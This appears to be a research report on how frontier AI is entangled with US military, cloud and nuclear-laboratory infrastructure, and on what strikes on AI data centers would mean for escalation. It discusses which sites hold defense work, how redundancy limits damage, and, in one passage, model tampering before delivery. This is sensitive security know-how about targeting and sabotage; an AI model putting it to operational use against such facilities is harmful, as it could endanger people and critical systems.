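Stanley's most quoted claim concerns the opening of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, when US forces fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Press reports credited Grok, as did the Justice Department, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*. But eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes Stanley as saying that Maven "enabled" the strikes, then adding that the result was a testament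 to the efficiency that Grok's government version makes possible.

The dates also make it doubtful that Grok did most of the work. The war had begun by March 1, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers, and just weeks earlier Claude had been the only frontier model on classified networks. Maven ran on Claude before moving to other suppliers. xAI had signed a preliminary agreement with the Pentagon sometime before May, so Grok may have contributed during those four days, but Claude probably contributed more.

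Stanley also disclosed that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and he estimates that two billion of them equal about 1.5 billion words. That is far more than any human staff could read, but it is a small load for a data center. Spread evenly over the day, it is about 23,000 tokens a second, which a few hundred modern chips could probably handle. A large training cluster has 100,000 or more. Demand would peak during a war, but even then the Pentagon could fit this work into a small, well-guarded building and keep a second copy running in another.

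### A training site becomes a military asset

Stanley's argument about the power plant matters more for entanglement than the strikes do. He wrote that if the lawsuit shut the turbines down, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, and that without continued improvements to Grok, the Pentagon would be less able to carry out its mission and "keep pace with adversaries".

A senior defense official has therefore told a federal court that a commercial training site, and the turbines that power it, contribute to American military strength. A foreign planner could cite his declaration as a military reason to attack Colossus. Lawyers would still argue over whether such an indirect contribution makes the site a lawful target. The declaration would also make it harder for American leaders to treat an attack on Colossus as only an attack on one company's business.

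Still, the government produced this document to win a lawsuit, and Stanley had reason to stress how much the Pentagon needs Grok. Lawyers for the NAACP pointed out that the Justice Department had not disputed the alleged permit violations. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, called the motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations".

Stanley's own account also shows that the Pentagon would have other models to turn to if Grok fell behind. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that he described Grok as one of just four models that support critical operations on the secret and top-secret networks. A summary on the investor site Webull instead counts four models fit for national security work in general and three for the classified networks.

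The harm Stanley described would come slowly. He argued that stopping the turbines would make later versions of Grok worse, not that it would immediately stop Grok from working on the top-secret network. A president would have months to decide on a response.

### How replaceable one model is

While Stanley was telling one court that the Pentagon could not tolerate a slowdown at xAI, the department was removing Anthropic's model, the one it had relied on most. Its break with Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a test of what happens when the military loses a frontier model.

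The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met with the company, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

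Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally applied the supply-chain label in early March, under two laws.

Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had planned. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) compared two nearly identical memos from Davies and found that the deadline had moved from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29. Republic World reports that Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks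 collapsed.

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including everything on Maven, which had switched "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had fought Anthropic for months, so he is not a neutral judge. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. On November 20 he told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That wording leaves room for other uses, possibly including cybersecurity. In the spring, after the ban, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic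 model unusually good at finding software flaws.

Each side has won one ruling so far. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring a reasonable fear that the model might fail the military, but not bad intent by the company. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

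If Michael's account is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced the model behind its main targeting software within a few months, during a war. That suggests that a strike on one developer's training campus would do little immediate damage to the armed forces. The switch was easier because Claude kept working until its replacements were ready and rival companies had comparable models to offer. After a strike on one developer's training machines, the deployed model would still work and rivals could still offer replacements. An attacker would have to cripple several developers at once to remove those alternatives.

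The episode is much weaker evidence about the machines that run the models. Having several suppliers doesn't help if an enemy destroys the few classified data centers where all their models run.

### Evidence of a nuclear role

The strongest hint of a nuclear connection is in Davies's order of March 6, 2026, to remove Anthropic's products. She told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. CBS News, which first obtained the memo, says it sets out steps for removing Anthropic's AI from key systems, "including those for nuclear weapons".

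Davies may have known that Claude was already in such systems, or she may have been ranking missions by importance in an order to the whole department, without knowing what anyone would find. Even if officials found something, "systems supporting nuclear weapons" could mean anything from a maintenance database to the links that carry launch orders. They might also have found something other than a working model, such as open-source code from Anthropic in a contractor's software. The ban covered contractors' products, and one government contracts lawyer told Reuters that contractors would struggle to prove that their software contained no such code.

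In the negotiations, Anthropic and the Pentagon also argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile in a hypothetical attack on the United States, according to a Washington Post report that the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* summarizes. The argument suggests that officials wanted to keep that option open, but it isn't evidence that the military has such a system.

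The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, used Claude. It told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models after Trump's order. But the agency works on the weapons themselves and has no part in warning of an attack or passing orders.

Stanley, who wanted to make Grok sound as important as possible, listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment as the missions it supports on Maven. If Grok had been helping to warn of missile attacks, he would have had a strong reason to mention it, although secrecy might have stopped him. Any connection between the models and missile warning is most likely indirect. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack also use ordinary intelligence, some of which may now pass through Maven and its models. If so, losing those models in a crisis could leave the officers with slower or poorer intelligence, though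 they would still have their satellites and radars.

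## Do commercial cloud regions carry defense work alongside civilian AI?

The AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks need computers, and the Pentagon rents many of its computers from companies that also host civilian AI. If one of those companies lost a data center, the damage to the military would depend on how close together the company keeps its military and civilian computing. The Pentagon's published rules on this get stricter as the work gets more secret.

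### The contracts

In December 2022 the Pentagon split a $9 billion cloud computing contract among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported. An earlier contract had gone to Microsoft alone, and the Pentagon started over after a long legal fight. The new contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data and was due to run until 2028, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. Military services and agencies place their own orders under it.

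The Pentagon's replacement cloud contract, UCM Core, could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that offers were due on October 6, 2026, and that only American "hyperscale" providers, which run data centers on the largest scale, could compete. AI developers also rent from these few companies, so the new contract will probably keep military and civilian customers with the same suppliers. The Pentagon plans a separate contract for smaller and newer companies in 2027.

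### Regions, zones and impact levels

A cloud company groups its data centers into regions, each in one geographic area, and divides most regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more buildings with their own power and cooling, far enough from the other zones that a single fire or flood shouldn't stop two of them. A customer picks a region and can run copies of its work in several zones.

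Anyone can rent computing in an ordinary region. The large American providers also run government regions, which offer public agencies and their contractors many of the same services on separate machines. For classified work there are secret and top-secret regions, which are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to the public internet.

To decide where a job can go, Pentagon officials give it an "impact level". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four of them in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

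| Level | Information | Who can share the hardware | Must the building be approved for classified work? | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Anyone | No | Anyone |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified, including data that directly supports military operations | Government agencies and their contractors, sometimes other companies | No | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
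| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies | No | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Up to secret | Federal agencies | Yes | US citizens |

The guide doesn't cover top-secret work, for which the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services. The Pentagon has revised the guide since January 2025. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, describes a later version with changed rules on facilities and personnel, so some details in the table may be out of date. The levels remain in use. MeriTalk's *DISA Seeks Enterprise ICAM Prototype to Close Security, Audit Gaps* describes a November 2026 request for software that would work at levels 5 and 6.

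### What military and civilian customers share

At level 5, the Pentagon requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. DISA applies this requirement to servers, storage, networks and the systems that the provider uses to manage them. It doesn't cover the space that houses the equipment until level 6. A level 5 server could therefore share a building, power and cooling with a bank's server.

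In one arrangement that DISA describes, a provider puts equipment that only the Pentagon uses in a cage, a room or even a few locked cabinets inside a commercial data center, with alarms, cameras and controlled entry. The provider manages the equipment through its own closed network. These measures protect well against spying and theft but offer little protection against a missile strike.

Level 4 allows still closer sharing. A provider can sometimes run level 4 work on the same physical servers as other companies' work if encryption or access controls keep the customers out of each other's data. Level 4 includes data that directly supports military operations, so the shared servers may be used for those operations as well as for office work.

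The levels are also a poor guide to how badly the military would miss a system. They set minimum standards for confidentiality and integrity, meaning protection against tampering. Each military customer has to judge for itself whether a service is reliable enough and write any special requirement into its contract. A unit might manage for a week without a secret archive but not for a day without its unclassified transport schedule, so the systems most likely to share a building with civilian customers are not necessarily the ones whose loss would matter least.

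Commercial and defense sites in separate buildings can still share staff and software. Below level 6, the citizenship rules allow the same American engineers to look after both government and commercial machines, although those with access to military data need background checks. At level 6, DISA expects a provider's secret service to be an exact or close copy of its commercial one. Bombing a commercial region would not damage the secret copy, but a flaw that an attacker found in the commercial software might also exist in the secret version. The attacker would still need a way onto the classified network to exploit it.

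### One provider, four jobs

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has all three kinds of region, so it is a convenient example of how work moves through the system. Suppose the Army wants to run four programs on it.

1. A recruiting website holds only public information, so it can go in an ordinary Azure region. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models from ordinary regions, so civilian AI may be running nearby.
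2. A unit's supply records are level 4. They would normally go to Azure Government, a separate set of regions for federal, state and local agencies and their contractors.
3. An unclassified national security system is level 5. Microsoft repeats the Pentagon's requirement of physical separation from non-federal customers on its own page about this level. Because Azure Government also serves states and cities, the Army's program needs servers that no state or city is using.
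4. A secret target list is level 6 and goes to Azure's secret regions. Staff reach it through the Pentagon's secret network, SIPRNet.

If an enemy destroyed an ordinary Azure region, the Army would lose its recruiting website, at least until it restored a copy elsewhere. The other three programs would probably keep running, unless Microsoft had put some of the government machines in the same buildings or on the same power supply. The Pentagon's rules allow this at levels 4 and 5.

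Training a frontier model can fill whole buildings, leaving little room for other customers' work. Inference is spread across many regions and fits more easily beside everyday defense work. So, judging only by the published rules, defense work seems more likely to share a building with a company's chatbot service than with its largest training run.

### Keeping the data in the United States

A Pentagon procurement rule, *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, requires cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas unless the data are on the Defense Department's own premises. The official who approves a system's security can authorize another location, and the contracting officer then notifies the company in writing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) says the aim is to keep foreigners and foreign governments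 from seizing or misusing the data. It also allows some bases abroad to qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country, and lets providers store temporary copies of non-sensitive data anywhere.

By default, then, an American company's commercial region in Europe or the Gulf should hold no sensitive Pentagon data. Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that Amazon did not answer when asked whether the damaged sites had been used for American military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps level 4, level 5 and classified operations in the United States, but that the Gulf sites could have held contractors' data and data unrelated to operations.

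Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, suggests that a military would be more likely to use overseas sites to run AI than to store data. Armed forces want computing close to the fighting because delays in sending data long distances can make AI less useful in an operation. But DISA's location requirement covers processing as well as storage, so a model working on Pentagon data in the Gulf would seem to need the same special permission. Just Security did not know of any such permission, though an outsider might not hear of one because the notice goes to the company.

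This restriction concentrates the Pentagon's rented computing on American soil, where many of the largest AI training sites also are. An attack on an overseas region is therefore less likely to damage American forces, and an attack on their main cloud systems would usually be an attack on the United States itself. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants cloud services closer to its overseas commands, which creates some pressure to move computing abroad. Under the current rule, those services would have to run on bases or under exceptions.

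The restriction covers only American government data. Amazon says in its publicity that about 85 percent of Bahrain's government data has moved to its cloud region there, according to DefenseScoop. A Gulf cloud region could therefore matter a great deal to the host government, and perhaps to its armed forces, without holding any Pentagon data.

### Why a contract does not identify a building

Public records contain a good deal of information about who works for the Pentagon but much less about where. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026), published in July 2026, reports that Amazon was the only bidder for a 30-month JWCC order worth $398 million. "Off-premise" means that the machines are not on Pentagon property. The published details don't identify a building or show whether the agency will use the machines to simulate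 missile intercepts or to store personnel files. They also came late, because the Pentagon can withhold such details for up to 90 days for security reasons.

An outsider also can't learn much from the approval system about which data centers carry defense work. DISA approves a cloud service rather than the data centers behind it. The provider gives its government customer a list of every place the data could be, but outsiders don't have that list. Even the list would show only where the data might be, since providers move work between machines as demand changes.

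An attacker that knows Amazon has defense contracts therefore still knows very little about any particular site, and has no reliable way to avoid military systems. If it hits a purely commercial site and claims the site was military, the company may be unwilling to contradict it publicly, as Amazon's silence about the Gulf sites suggests.

### How much one loss would stop

A customer with copies in other zones or regions can sometimes switch to one of them within seconds of losing a site. Just Security argues that an attacker would gain little by striking one of several data centers, because military data would remain accessible elsewhere.

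The protection depends on what the customer bought. An agency that keeps its only working system in one zone may lose it for days if that zone fails, even if it has backups of the data. AI also makes redundancy more expensive, because storing a second copy of a model's weights costs little, but keeping spare chips idle to run it costs a lot. A military customer might have its data in three places but enough GPUs to run its models in only one.

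Zones also protect better against accidents than against a deliberate attack, which can hit several of them at once. Drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and services there were still disrupted ten days later, on March 11. Customers with copies in another region were better off if that region had spare machines and the network could carry the extra traffic.

Redundancy can remove some of the pressure on a nuclear-armed victim to react, because commanders whose systems switched over successfully still have the capability even though they lost a building. But they have to know that the switch worked, and a second attack a few minutes later could make them doubt that the remaining copies would last.

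### Other countries' armed forces

Armed forces outside the United States also use commercial clouds, under their own rules. *NATO's Digital Modernisation* (Calcara, 2025), a paper that Microsoft helped to fund, describes how Ukraine moved sensitive government data to the cloud in response to Russian cyberattacks and the destruction of its infrastructure. The move kept vital government information available to the public and supported military command and control. If the servers are in a NATO country, Russia cannot destroy them without attacking a member of the alliance. This protects Ukraine's data, but it also gives Russia a military interest in data centers that mostly serve other users.

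Twenty-two NATO members agreed in 2024 to acquire the first classified cloud for the whole alliance. Calcara quotes a NATO official who wants it quickly so that commands can use machine-learning tools. The members have chosen different national cloud systems, which the alliance will have to connect, and these may not all separate military and civilian work the way the Pentagon does.

In the best-known case of an army using an ordinary commercial region abroad, Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model on Azure. In 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access, according to Just Security. It did not cut off the Israeli military as a whole, which also used Amazon's cloud.

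In this case, Israel's army kept wartime intelligence with a commercial provider in the Netherlands and used civilian AI through the same provider. Dutch companies renting from the same region would have had no way of knowing. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but nothing in this account connects them to the Dutch servers. A strike on the servers would have threatened Israel's intelligence work but, as far as anyone has reported, not its nuclear deterrent.

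A provider has more control when it runs the machines itself. Microsoft could withdraw Unit 8200's services because they ran on its own infrastructure, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

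## Do nuclear weapons laboratories share their computers with frontier AI?

Three American laboratories design and maintain nuclear warheads: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They share a classified supercomputer that runs an OpenAI model, and the agency that oversees them has begun putting warhead data in an Amazon cloud. They therefore share models and suppliers with frontier AI. But they mostly run or adapt models that companies trained elsewhere, so attacking the laboratories would do little to slow AI development.

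### Stockpile stewardship

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. It began the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995 to make sure its warheads would still work, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains them.

Many of the warheads are decades old. Their plutonium and explosives change with age, and replacement parts may come from a different factory or process. Scientists have to work out whether such a warhead would still explode with the intended force and stay safe in a fire or a crash.

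The laboratories study nuclear weapons partly by experiment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) says its National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, gathers data on how materials behave in extreme conditions and whether a weapon would survive an enemy's defenses. Scientists combine such measurements with records of old tests to simulate a whole warhead on a supercomputer. Rob Neely, who directs weapons computing at Livermore, said simulations on its newest large machine could also account for manufacturing flaws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Sandia's computers simulate, among other things, what would happen if one warhead exploded near another, according to Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026).

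Stewardship is separate from NC3. If all of the stewardship computers stopped tonight, early-warning satellites could still detect an attack, the military could still launch missiles on the President's order, and the warheads would be as reliable as they were the day before.

The harm would build up over years as the laboratories lost confidence in their judgments about aging warheads and work on new ones fell behind schedule. The government might also feel more pressure to resume explosive testing. President Trump has already raised the idea. In October 2025 he said he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our nuclear weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, a day after Los Alamos announced a new weapons supercomputer, according to the American Institute of Physics. New tests would be a serious consequence of losing the computers, but diplomats would have months to deal with it.

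### El Capitan

Livermore's main weapons computer, El Capitan, cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. It was the fastest in the world when it appeared in November 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* now lists it second, at 1.809 exaflops (about 1.8 quintillion calculations a second). It draws about 30 megawatts, roughly 3 percent of the gigawatt that a single AI training run may soon need. Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that Livermore planned to move it onto a classified network in March 2025.

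El Capitan also does some AI work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) expected it to support work on new materials and on the W87-1 and W93 warheads, along with "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data". The laboratory probably meant that engineers would train an existing model a little further on their own documents, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training.

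A computer built for warhead simulations would be an odd choice for training a frontier model. The simulations need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits so that rounding errors don't build up over a long calculation. AI training can use much less precise numbers, often 8 bits. Chipmakers increasingly design for AI, and the head of Sandia's high-performance computing team told Reuters that finding suitable chips had become "a bit stressful". Sandia is testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, as an alternative.

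The computers best suited to simulating warheads and to training chatbots are becoming less alike. The laboratories also want AI, and can either buy separate machines for it or accept a compromise between the two designs. Livermore's newer cluster, Lynx, will mostly run simulations while its managers work out where AI fits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

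### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. By August Venado was running one of them, o3, on a classified network. The supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, plus 920 units without GPUs, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at all three weapons laboratories use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

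Los Alamos describes running a finished model on Venado, although an Nvidia executive called the machine a "frontier AI factory". Venado has about a fortieth as many GPUs as a 100,000-chip training cluster. OpenAI would lose almost nothing if Venado were destroyed, because it would still have the weights and its own chips.

In its first year, Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer did open research on materials, disease treatment and the power grid. The laboratory then moved it to classified work. An attacker relying on a 2024 list of civilian supercomputers would have wrongly assumed a year later that Venado was still civilian.

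The copy at Los Alamos, like the Pentagon's copies of Claude, would survive an attack on its developer's training campus, but someone could tamper with a model before delivery. Weapons scientists would probably check anything important against experiments and simulations, so a corrupted model looks less dangerous in a weapons laboratory than in a targeting system, where people have less time to check.

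Los Alamos says staff at the national laboratories use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, and NNSA used Claude as well until Trump's ban.

### Warhead data in Amazon's cloud

In June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon, for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is a legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. According to NNSA (2026), this was the first cloud service authorized across the agency to handle such data at the secret level. Engineers will use it for product development, simulation and data analysis, and it will connect the laboratories to the plants that make warhead parts. A few years earlier, GovCIO Media & Research's *Nuclear Security Administration Targets Commercial Cloud For Classified Data* described the agency's plan for classified commercial cloud as still "in very early stages".

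NNSA did not say where the machines are. Amazon's vice president for government work credited the company's "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", so the machines are probably at Amazon's government sites, away from its commercial regions.

Sharing data centers looks like the most likely way for an attack on AI to hit nuclear weapons work by accident. An enemy that bombed one of Amazon's classified data centers to stop the Pentagon from running AI models there could also cut off engineers designing a warhead, and might not learn this until American officials accused it of attacking the nuclear arsenal. Even then, the immediate loss would be design work, some of which could continue elsewhere. Livermore hosts a separate classified computing hub for the weapons complex.

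### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026 the government had committed more than $5 billion, and the program's consortium had over 340 members, including 157 companies (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By November the program had 297 projects and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from its partners (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

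Those totals mix weapons work with open science. One of the program's official challenges is to design weapons systems faster, while others concern chronic disease and the power grid. A project's location also doesn't show its purpose. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Some of the research will also run on commercial machines, since Microsoft has offered $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits.

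Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened the first of the program's new supercomputers, Lux, in November 2026. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips. Genesis projects get half of its time, and the rest goes to AMD and other paying customers, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The early projects include fusion plant design, river forecasting and custom AI models for new materials, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Lux's security rules allow export-controlled data, but the machine is not for classified work.

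Private companies can rent Lux, a government laboratory's computer, to train AI, but it is too small to matter much to a frontier developer. A company that bought all the paid time for a year would get about 14 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips uses in about six days.

The Argonne machines could be used for frontier AI, but Argonne, near Chicago, is a science laboratory and does not design warheads. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two computers there, Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* quotes Ian Buck of Nvidia as saying that Argonne would get the same technology as "all major AI labs", for use by "all of the scientists".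 Particle News' *Nvidia and Oracle Join DOE to Build Solstice and Equinox AI Supercomputers*, an aggregator's summary, says the computers will support training frontier models, though that could mean large scientific models rather than a successor to ChatGPT.

Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but in July the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still described both machines as in the "early stages of development".

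Los Alamos is getting two more machines, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, both built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA (2026) says the chips will handle both simulation and AI agents but gives no chip counts. Mission replaces a computer that does weapons calculations. Vision is probably the basic research machine that Los Alamos said in 2025 it was planning.

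| Machine | Size | Main work | Role in frontier AI | Would destroying it slow frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | 1.8 exaflops | Classified warhead simulation | Probably adapts models | No |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia GPU chips | Classified research for the weapons laboratories | Runs an OpenAI model | No |
| Mission, Los Alamos (2027) | No count given | Weapons calculations | Will probably run models | Probably not |
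| Vision, Los Alamos (2028) | No count given | Probably basic research | Will probably run models | Probably not |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD chips | Genesis science and paid use | Trains smaller scientific models | Hardly |
| Equinox, Argonne (planned) | 10,000 Nvidia chips | Science | Could run or adapt models | Hardly |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 100,000 Nvidia chips | Science, with some security uses | Could train a frontier model | Possibly, once built |

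### What an attack on a weapons laboratory would mean

An attacker trying to delay a frontier model would do better to hit the company training it than a weapons laboratory. This could change if the government took over frontier AI development during a crisis, because it would need secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and the laboratories have both. A rival might also misjudge what the laboratories do today. The Energy Department has begun calling the Genesis Mission "Super Intelligence" for science, which could add to the confusion when American strategists are arguing that states will sabotage any bid for superintelligence.

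A missile strike on Los Alamos or Livermore would leave all of the United States' deployed weapons and warning systems intact. It would also be poor evidence that a nuclear strike was coming, because an enemy planning one would target missile silos, submarines and command links before a supercomputer. On that reasoning, American leaders should feel little pressure to use nuclear weapons first. The 2018 threat to consider nuclear retaliation for attacks on command and warning systems wouldn't obviously apply to a laboratory.

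But a president is unlikely to see it as an attack on a computer. An enemy would have bombed a laboratory on American soil that designs the country's nuclear weapons, probably killing some of the people who know how to maintain them. Los Alamos also handles plutonium, and a strike that scattered any of it would look much worse on the news than the attacker intended. The president would react more to what the site stands for than to what the United States had lost. A president who wanted to show resolve might well put bombers or submarines on alert, with the risks that Acton describes.

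Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine hit its strategic bombers, which are much closer to being usable nuclear forces than a laboratory is. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and an American president would be facing an attacker that has them.

Some of this alarm could extend to computers that have nothing to do with weapons. Oak Ridge's science laboratory shares a federal reservation with Y-12, the plant that makes uranium parts for American warheads. If a missile were aimed at Lux, a computer that forecasts river levels, American commanders could not be sure until the missile landed that it wasn't aimed at Y-12. Private companies want to build much larger AI data centers on Energy Department land.

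## Why are AI data centers being built on military bases and nuclear sites?

The federal government owns a lot of land suited to data centers, including old uranium plants with high-capacity power lines and Army bases with thousands of unused acres. Since 2025 it has offered some of this land to companies that want to build AI campuses. By late 2026 it had picked developers for three nuclear sites and two Army bases, although several still had to negotiate a final lease. The government is using these sites mostly for their space, electricity and speed of construction, and also for their physical security.

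### Two presidential orders

President Joe Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) in his last week in office. It ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could build data centers for training frontier AI. The companies would pay a fair price for the land and cover all other costs. They would also have to supply enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and aim to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

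Biden's order would also have tied the tenants to the armed forces. The two departments were to require them to help assess the security implications of any model developed on the site. Where procurement law allowed, tenants would have had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national security work, including military use, at market rates or better.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. It directs agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review and to speed up permits, including those for building on polluted industrial land. It also directs the Pentagon to lease land on its bases, when it sees fit, to support its "energy, workforce, and mission needs". The order does not require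 tenants to share models or computing with the military, so any military role now depends on the individual lease.

### What each side gets

AI campuses need hundreds of acres. Developers plan to use 600 acres at the former enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, for a data center and another 500 for a gas plant and batteries, according to the project's fact sheet, Paducah American Energy Hub (2026). Two Army bases, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, have each offered more than 1,200 acres to a single developer.

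Electricity is probably a bigger attraction. The government's Cold War enrichment plants used enormous amounts of power to force uranium gas through thousands of barriers, and the sites still have good grid connections. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists Paducah's existing transmission lines, water supply and fiber-optic links among its advantages. There is also room to build new power plants next to the data centers.

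Building elsewhere has become harder because many people don't want a data center near them. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area in a University of Pennsylvania survey in August 2026. Building on federal land doesn't avoid every obstacle. For example, Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the contract to supply power to Paducah.

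Military bases and weapons sites also have fences, guards and controlled entry, which help against spying and sabotage, the lower steps on the escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

The Army wants electricity from its tenants, and it seems to see data centers partly as a way to get someone else to pay for a power station. In November 2026 it offered 25-year leases on land at nine more bases and said it would consider proposals for a power plant alone but not for a data center alone, according to Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. Tenants must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*.

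### Where the projects stand

The U.S. Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025 and in July chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. By late 2026 it had announced developers for only two of the four and had added a much larger project at Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest known status | Other work at the site |
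|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield (data center), NextEra (power) | 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW gas plant, 2.6 GW of batteries | Chosen by July 2026, final documents still to negotiate | Closed enrichment plant, cleanup |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of power | Lease talks from July 2026 | Tritium for warheads, cleanup |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turning proposals down for now (August 2026) | Uranium parts for warheads, science laboratory |
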